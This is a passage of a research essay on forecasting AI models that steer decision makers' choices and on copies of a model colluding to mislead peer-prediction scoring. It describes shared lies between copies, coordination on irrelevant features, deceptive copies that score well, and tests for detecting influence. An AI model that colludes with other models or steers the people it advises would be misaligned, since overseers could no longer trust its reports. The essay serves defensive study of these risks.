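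Copies don't always answer alike, because language models generate text partly at random. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate how similar they must be to coordinate. A model considering a change to its choice assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise stay as it is. Suppose both copies are honest, and each would gain 0.01, on the scale of the log score, if the decision maker took action 2. A copy that lies gains 0.01 if the other lies too and loses 0.223 if it doesn't, so lying is worthwhile only if b is above about 96%. If the gain were 0.1, the threshold would be 69%. A copy with no stake in the decision gains nothing by lying, so even a small chance that the other stays honest is a reason to tell the truth.

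Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the 96% to more than 99.5%, but this doesn't help if a copy is certain that the other will match it. Adding forecasters helps if each departs from the pattern independently. If each of nine rivals has a 96% chance of joining in a lie, all nine join only 69% of the time. A single honest report is enough to make the decision maker take action 1.

The decision maker can also question the copies in turn. Suppose the second copy sees that the first has reported 0.2 for action 1. The second copy's choice is then no longer evidence about the first report, so both decision theories recommend reporting the true 0.5, which gains 0.223. A first copy that foresees this will not lie. Hudson's arrangement for published forecasts already has this advantage, because the other forecasters answer after seeing the published one. It can still fail if a model commits in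 advance to one policy for both positions and follows it when its turn comes.

### Models that know how similar they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that causal reasoners can also coordinate without communicating if they can observe how similar they are. In its model, two people each choose a policy for their own AI agent, and before acting, each agent sees a single number that measures how much the two policies differ.

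The paper's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In one version, cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives oneself 1 point. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player's policy is a threshold. The player sees a number, equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold.

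If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one person lowers their agent's threshold to 0.9, their agent defects 20% of the time, which raises their score by 0.2 points. But the policies now differ, so the other agent defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first person's score by 0.3 points. Neither person gains by lowering their agent's threshold.

Two forecasters could keep up a shared lie in the same way. Each would report 0.2 for action 1 if the other's policy was identical to its own, and would otherwise tell the truth. If one switched to honesty, the other would report honestly too, so the one that switched would score zero instead of gaining 0.223. Neither could gain by switching, even if neither had a stake in the outcome. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes forecasters cannot respond to each other's policies. So a decision maker has good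 reason not to tell a forecaster which model it is competing against.

Recent language models rarely cooperate in such games when they know nothing about how similar they are. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four games of this kind against each other. When they played only once, the recent models consistently defected, and only the older GPT-4o sometimes cooperated. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports an average result of 0.072 on a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation.

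Telling the models that they are similar changes this. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% and had each model play a prisoner's dilemma ten times at each score. Six of them always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. By the researchers' formula, cooperating is the better choice in this game once similarity exceeds 50%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but less at higher scores and never at 100%.

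The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest. They seldom mentioned the common good, and as the score rose, they argued more often that the other player would reach the same decision. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision maker even at 100%, which is how a forecaster should reason under relative scores. More capable models may be less likely to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues quote an evaluation by the AI company Anthropic, which found that more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favourably.

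A model may also act on a similarity that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the researchers told them the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models that read each other's reasoning on a very hard exam rated themselves as similar, although their answers often differed. Letting forecasters read each other's reasoning could therefore encourage this kind of coordination.

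None of these experiments involved forecasting, and the prisoner's dilemma offers both players a clear gain from cooperating. Under relative scores, forecasters gain from a shared lie only through their stake in the outcome, so a model with a small stake should need much more than 60% to 80% similarity before it joins the lie. Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which is another reason to use at least three forecasters.

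### Settling on the obvious answer

In simple peer prediction, two models that always report h score higher than two honest ones. Other scoring formulas have the same problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a proof for schemes with two participants, one question and two possible answers. If such a scheme asks only for the answer and makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has an equilibrium in which the participants score higher and their answers reveal nothing.

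The participants still have to choose the same answer. To test whether people manage this, *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) recruited more than 3,000 people online to play a Halloween game. In each round, three or four players each secretly received a sweet from the same house. The two kinds of house gave out two types of sweet in different proportions. Each player then claimed to have one type or the other and was paid according to how the claims compared. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the claims from earlier rounds.

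Under one such payment rule, honest players earn $0.91 a round on average, while players who all claim the same type earn $1.20 or $1.50. When identical claims paid more than honesty, most players coordinated on claims that had nothing to do with their sweets. Rules under which identical claims paid less than honesty or were not an equilibrium discouraged identical claims but didn't make the players honest. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently honest.

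The experiment may exaggerate the problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that the task took little effort and that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, though a real organiser would want to tell them. The players also had 20 or 30 rounds to learn what the others were doing, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that they used those rounds to coordinate.

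Language models may not need such practice. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter, and repeated each question 50 times. They used three versions of the instructions and also asked 301 people the same questions. The table shows how often two independent answers matched.

| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
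|---|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other's answer | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Avoid the other's answer | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Much of the matching is habit, since the models often agreed when they had no reason to. But they also looked for an answer that others would choose. The number 1 made up 5.8% of the models' answers when the researchers asked for any positive number, and 78.8% when the models had to match another model.

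In an informal experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, five models from different companies tried to match each other's answers to 75 prompts. On average, each model matched between 1.64 and 1.84 of the other four. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. One reader objected that the matches could come from shared bias rather than reasoning about the other models, and the experimenter replied with a passage in which a model considered what the others would choose. Results from Ballestero and colleagues suggest that both bias and reasoning contribute, because different models matched 37% of the time without a reward for matching and 53% with one.

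Only a few probabilities, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, are obvious ones for a model to report. Under relative scores, reporting one of these is a poor choice unless it happens to be right, because an honest rival scores better once the outcome is known. Payments based only on comparing reports with each other don't have this protection.

### Agreeing on an irrelevant feature

Dasgupta and Ghosh fix this by subtracting a point when reports on different companies match. Under their rule, honest reporting scores 0.18 and always reporting h scores zero.

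But suppose that half of the companies publish annual reports of more than 100 pages, and that length is unrelated to whether a company is sound. If both models report h for companies with long reports and l for the rest, their reports always match on the same company and match half the time on different ones. Each model earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If one model went back to reporting honestly while the other kept using length, their reports would match half the time in both comparisons and the honest model would earn zero, so neither would gain by switching.

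The feature doesn't have to divide the companies equally. If a share x of the companies have it, each model earns 2x(1 − x) by following it. This is more than 0.18 for any share between 10% and 90%.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the problem is general. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays and can easily see the length and the grammatical errors. A payment rule that uses only the grades cannot separate those based on quality from those based on such features. If all participants can see such a feature, no such rule that works without advance knowledge of how their evidence arises can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium that pays best. The participants must still choose the same feature, but the matching experiments suggest that language models would often do so.

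Gao and colleagues recommend checking some reports against a trusted evaluation and paying a fixed fee for the rest. They show that this needs fewer checks than combining trusted evaluations with peer prediction.

The company example shows why. Suppose the organiser finds out whether some of the companies are sound, and scores reports on those companies with the same formula, using the truth in place of the other model's report. On those companies, an honest model earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and a model that follows the length of the report earns zero. If the organiser uses peer prediction for the unchecked companies, it must check more than about 52% of companies for honesty to earn more than a shared focus on length. If it pays a fixed fee for unchecked companies and reading the documents takes the models no effort, any chance of a check makes honesty the better choice, whatever the other model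 does.

### Shared mistakes that look like confirmation

Honest models can also mislead the decision maker if they make the same mistakes. The table shows what happens in the company example if the second model's finding sometimes just repeats the first model's.

| How often the second finding repeats the first | Chance that the company is sound if both find h | Average payment for honesty |
|---|---|---|
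| Never | 94% | 0.18 |
| Half the time | 86% | 0.34 |
| Always | 80% | 0.50 |

The second report becomes less informative, but the repaired form of peer prediction pays more for it.

Ballestero and colleagues cite evidence from Kim and others (2025) that language models' answers are highly correlated even when those answers are wrong. They also cite two studies in which responses to open-ended requests were very similar, even across different models. These findings don't show how often models make the same mistake about future events.

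Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tests whether the Bayesian truth serum, which favours surprisingly common answers, is more accurate than a majority vote. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and every version Liu tried was less accurate than the vote. The difference was about one point but statistically significant, and a smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

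Liu attributes this partly to shared training data, because the truth serum assumes that participants' evidence is independent given the truth. However, it reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by 21% to 32% compared with majority voting, which could help a decision maker who needs probabilities. Liu used the method only to combine answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding models based on their truth serum scores would make them more honest.

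Similarity between models is more dangerous when several of them deceive. In the peer prediction method of Qiu and colleagues, a separate model, the expert, predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict the others. The researchers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told one, two or three of them to answer deceptively.

With an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver among the four copies scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers scored better when there were two or three of them. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. With this smaller expert, a copy also generally scored better by being honest than by switching to deception, however many of the others were deceptive.

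Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the participants' answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and lowers the deceiver's score more. Their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone and don't address collusion. Their experiment always included at least one honest copy of the model, but if training made a model deceptive, all its copies would probably be deceptive.

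### Equal knowledge without linked choices

Relative scores work best when the forecasters know the same things, but the decision maker can't distinguish shared knowledge from shared error just by seeing that their reports agree. It can learn more by testing the forecasters on questions with known answers. If two models are each wrong on 20% of the questions, both will be wrong on 4% if their errors are independent, and on 20% if they always make the same errors.

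Each forecaster must also treat its rival's report as fixed, which two models with identical knowledge can still do. The decision maker can test this by asking a model the same question several times and describing the rival as an exact copy, as a different model or not at all. If the forecast changes with the description, something besides the model's knowledge of the event is affecting it. The forecasts are better evidence of this than the model's written reasoning. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy, the models' written reasoning about the other player changed considerably, but their answers hardly changed on average.

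Giving the same documents to models from different developers is probably better than using copies of one model. The documents give the models much of the same knowledge, but because the models were trained separately, their choices and mistakes are less likely to match. In the matching experiment, different models agreed less often than copies did under every instruction, but more often than people.

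## Training models on these scores and testing the result

Hudson's theorems describe forecasters that have already reached an equilibrium. A developer would have to train a model to reach that equilibrium, and may need to repair a model that has already learned to influence decisions.

### A simulated decision maker

Hudson tested relative scores as a training signal in a small simulated world. Eight numbers describe each situation, and a decision maker chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of eight outcomes. A neural network with random weights takes in the eight numbers and the chosen action and gives the true probability of each outcome. The forecaster is a second network that has to learn these probabilities.

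The decision maker has randomly generated preferences. It calculates each action's expected utility from the most favourable forecast, then chooses using a softmax rule, which gives every action some chance of being chosen and a greater chance to those with higher expected utility.

Ordinary gradient updates don't reward influence, so Hudson built the reward in, by making each update take account of how a change in the forecasts would change the decision. Let d(a) be the probability that the decision maker takes action a, and s(a) the expected log score of the forecast for that action. The forecaster's expected score is the sum of d(a)s(a) over all actions. A small change in the forecasts changes this sum by

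sum of d(a) × (change in s(a)) + sum of s(a) × (change in d(a)).

The first part rewards accuracy. The second rewards the forecaster for moving the decision maker towards actions with high scores.

Hudson compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, the forecaster receives its own score. In the second, it receives its score minus that of an identical copy, which the update treats as fixed. The two scores are equal for every action, so zero replaces s(a) in the second sum and the reward for influence disappears. In the third, the forecaster competes against a slightly different version of itself, created by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Hudson used dropout in all three so that only the scoring would differ.

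The baseline forecaster became the most accurate about the actions that the decision maker took, so a developer who looked only at this measure would have preferred this forecaster. But its accuracy across all eight actions, weighted equally, rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving at about the same point. With either kind of relative score, both measures of accuracy improved and utility kept rising. Both kinds differed significantly from the baseline in statistical tests.

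Hudson explains that the baseline's errors reinforce themselves. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster expects a score 0.131 higher if the decision maker takes action 2 instead of action 1. If its forecast for action 1 has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, the difference grows to 0.354, so the incentive to steer the decision maker away from action 1 is nearly three times as strong. Training also discourages the forecaster from correcting the error, because a better forecast would make the decision maker more likely to take action 1.

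This pattern is a useful warning sign, but it is hard to see outside a simulation because nobody can check the forecasts for actions that weren't taken. So if a forecaster's score is rising but its advice isn't producing better results, that is a reason to investigate further.

### Removing a habit of steering

In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer the decision maker and tried to train this behavior out of it. The experiment compared the two kinds of relative score with ordinary accuracy training. Hudson removed the reward for influence from the updates in the accuracy training, which made it resemble training on historical data.

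Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as ordinary training, as expected, since the updates are nearly the same. The dropout version removed the steering faster and ended with higher accuracy and utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over ordinary training but not over the identical copy.

Hudson has offered two guesses about why dropout helped. The preprint suggests that it led the decision maker to take a wider range of actions during training. The published paper suggests that small differences between the forecasts help correct a persistent error in them. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, but one version of the model reports 0.25 and the other 0.2. The first outscores the second by 0.08 on average whenever the decision maker takes this action. It therefore gains by raising its forecast, which makes the action look better and also brings the forecast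 closer to the truth.

The results changed little when Hudson replaced the log rule with the Brier rule, averaged the forecasts instead of following the most favourable one, or used more than two forecasters. Pretraining the model on historical data also made no major difference, and neither did restricting the choice to actions with above-median expected utility.

The last of these checks matters because the softmax rule gives every action some chance of being chosen, so every forecast sometimes counts towards the score. Hudson's main theorem instead covers a decision maker that always takes the action that looks best and never tests the others. Restricting the choice to the better half of the actions removes only part of this difference.

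Hudson built the reward for influence into the updates, so the simulation can't show how often ordinary training would produce a model that steers. It also can't show whether relative scores would restrain a model that searches for high-scoring forecasts on its own, or one that begins to steer only after deployment. Because the updates treat the rival as fixed, the copies could neither reason that they would choose alike nor make an agreement. Hudson would like to see the method tested in a more complex environment, especially one with real-world data.

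### Training language models without known answers

Qiu and colleagues trained language models on a peer-prediction score. Each round has a source, a target and an expert. The source is the model whose answer the method scores, the target is another model that answered the same question, and the expert is a separate model that tries to predict the target's answer. The source receives

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

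where P is the expert's probability. The models take turns in the roles, and each one's score adds up over all its rounds as the source.

In the company example, the expert initially gives a 50% chance that the target will report h. If an honest source reports h, the expert raises this to 68%. The source then scores 0.31 if the target reports h and −0.45 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.07. If the source had found h but reported l, its average score would be −0.21. If both models always reported h and the expert knew this, the source's answer wouldn't change the expert's forecast, so the score would be zero.

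Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. The proof covers models that alter the answer they have found, but not models that ignore it and follow some other feature they can all see. If both models based their answers on the length of a company's annual report, and the expert didn't notice, each would score 0.69. A very weak expert may be more likely to miss such a pattern.

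The proof also assumes that the models and the expert start from the same beliefs. A second theorem relaxes this assumption but requires many participants and experts. If starting beliefs in the company example differ by up to a factor of two, and the organiser wants 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.05 by lying, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and the same number of experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so this guarantee doesn't apply to its results.

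For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it less truthful, then tried to repair it without using the correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters supplied the probabilities for the scores. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones to make 120,000 examples, and trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

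Training on these scores recovered most of the accuracy the damaged model had lost. It also worked better than training on the ratings of a model judge, which reads an answer and grades it directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The same training barely changed undamaged models.

The scores are much less reliable for judging whether a particular answer is correct. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for experts and judges of different sizes.

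| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong answer always gives low correlations. That explains why the correlations are small, but not why some are negative. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score worse than incorrect ones.

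The correlation is stronger, at 0.50, when the researchers compare average scores with average accuracy in each domain. But it varies widely by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The poor results may be more relevant to forecasting, because many forecasting questions depend on knowledge of current affairs.

A smaller expert isn't always better either. When one copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered honestly and another deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, 44% with one of 3 billion and 74% with one of 7 billion. The researchers advise trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best, so a developer still needs some way to check answers.

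The experiment shows that a comparison between models can make one of them more truthful. Because all of its questions have fixed answers, it can't show what happens when publishing an answer changes which answer is correct.

### Forecasting models trained on past events

Developers now train language models directly on the outcomes of real events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions until it matched or beat OpenAI's o1. Its bets returned more than 10% in simulated trading on Polymarket. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) improved the Brier score of Qwen3-32B by 27% by rewarding its forecasts according to proper scoring rules once events had resolved.

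Some newer models also search for evidence themselves. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search the web before forecasting, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and a reward based on the Brier score. Software filters restricted the model to information published before each question's cutoff date. On 265 test questions, its Brier loss was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is too small to show that the trained model was better, but it cost only about 5% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.5.

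Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built the largest training set among these projects for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The forecaster names an answer and gives a probability q that it is right. The forecaster receives 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong, plus a reward for accuracy.

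If the forecaster is honest, the expected value of the first reward is q², which rises as the named answer becomes more likely. A model that could make its own answer come true would therefore earn a higher reward by doing so. The model couldn't do this in training because the answers were already in the newspapers, and the same is true of any training on resolved events. Such training can neither reward influence nor measure it, and no published project of this kind appears to have tested whether its model influences outcomes once people read the forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the field's main challenges.

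Several of these projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes multiple forecasts for each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its simplest form, this comparison is a relative score multiplied by a constant, which is seven eighths for a group of eight forecasts. All eight are scored against the same past outcome, so none can gain by changing it.

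A developer could lose this protection when moving from past events to live ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change its environment and the developer retrains it on the changed data. The outcome is still fixed if the developer compares several new forecasts against each recorded outcome. But if the developer publishes one forecast for each of many similar companies and reinforces the best-scoring forecasts across all the companies, training would favour forecasts that make the outcome more predictable, as policy gradients can.

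A model can also make extreme forecasts without trying to influence its readers. Lee and colleagues warn that a model can earn rewards by moving towards 0% or 100% without good evidence, especially when it has few similar events to learn from. *AlphaBet* (2026), another project that trains forecasting agents on outcomes, cites a finding by Bereket and Leskovec that a normalisation step in standard GRPO can make models overconfident. A test for influence therefore has to distinguish a model that exaggerates to sway its readers from one that exaggerates regardless of who reads its forecasts.

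### A procedure for testing influence

A developer can first confirm that a test can detect steering by trying it on a model trained to steer, like the baseline in Hudson's simulation. The table lists four checks and the closest thing to each that researchers have tried.

| Check | Tried so far |
|---|---|
| Compare published with withheld forecasts | Armstrong and O'Rourke, with a small network and simulated companies |
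| Vary who sees the forecast | No known trial |
| Take other acceptable actions at random | Hudson, in simulation, as part of training |
| Replace a rival with an outside model | Qiu and colleagues mixed model families, on questions with fixed answers |

For the first check, the developer randomly decides whether to publish each forecast or keep it secret until the outcome is known, and tells the forecaster the decision before it answers. Suppose the company in the funding example has a 60% chance of success if nobody reads the forecast. A lone forecaster that maximises its expected Brier score reports 0.6 when the forecast is secret and 1 when it is public, but the company succeeds only 80% of the time after a public forecast. A merely overconfident model would exaggerate in both cases.

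Public and secret forecasts can differ without any steering, because publishing a forecast can change which forecast is correct, as it did in Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation. The developer therefore has to compare each group of forecasts with its own outcomes. Under the log rule, the exaggeration is only about 11 percentage points, so detecting it reliably takes about 130 published forecasts of similar events. Boeken and colleagues propose an estimator that measures the error without penalising the forecaster for hard questions, but it requires two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast.

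Checking accuracy alone can miss a forecast that is nearly self-fulfilling, so the developer should also compare how often the event happens after public forecasts with how often it happens after secret ones. A large difference shows that publishing the forecasts affected how often the event happened, but not that the forecaster intended this effect.

In the second check, the developer changes the audience but keeps the evidence the same. Suppose that raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the company's true chance by 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how many investors read it. An honest forecaster reports 0.60 to all three audiences, because that remains the fixed point. One that maximises its expected Brier score reports about 0.61, 0.68 and 1, respectively. The developer can also include questions whose outcomes no reader could affect, such as tomorrow's weather. If those forecasts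 change with the audience, the model is reacting to something other than its influence on the event.

The third check is for the warning sign in Hudson's simulation, where forecasts for neglected actions became less accurate. In a small share of decisions, the decision maker takes another acceptable action at random, without telling the forecaster in advance which decisions these will be. Doing this in 2% of 1,000 similar decisions provides 20 tests. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance of success to an action that succeeds half the time, the decision maker would expect 4 successes but see about 10. If the forecast were right, the chance of 10 or more successes would be only 0.3%. The decision maker should use only the random decisions for this comparison, since new information may have influenced the others. This method can't check forecasts for actions that are too dangerous to take.

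The last check looks for forecasters that mislead the decision maker together. The developer replaces one of them with a model from another company, or with a human expert, without announcing the change. If the remaining model's forecasts were honest and the replacement has the same information, the replacement's relative score should average zero. If both original models had been giving the same dishonest forecast about an action, an honest replacement would outscore the remaining model whenever the decision maker took that action. The replacement might also score higher because it has better information, so the developer should compare the two on past events. If the replacement scores higher only when a decision depends on the forecast, better information is a less likely explanation.
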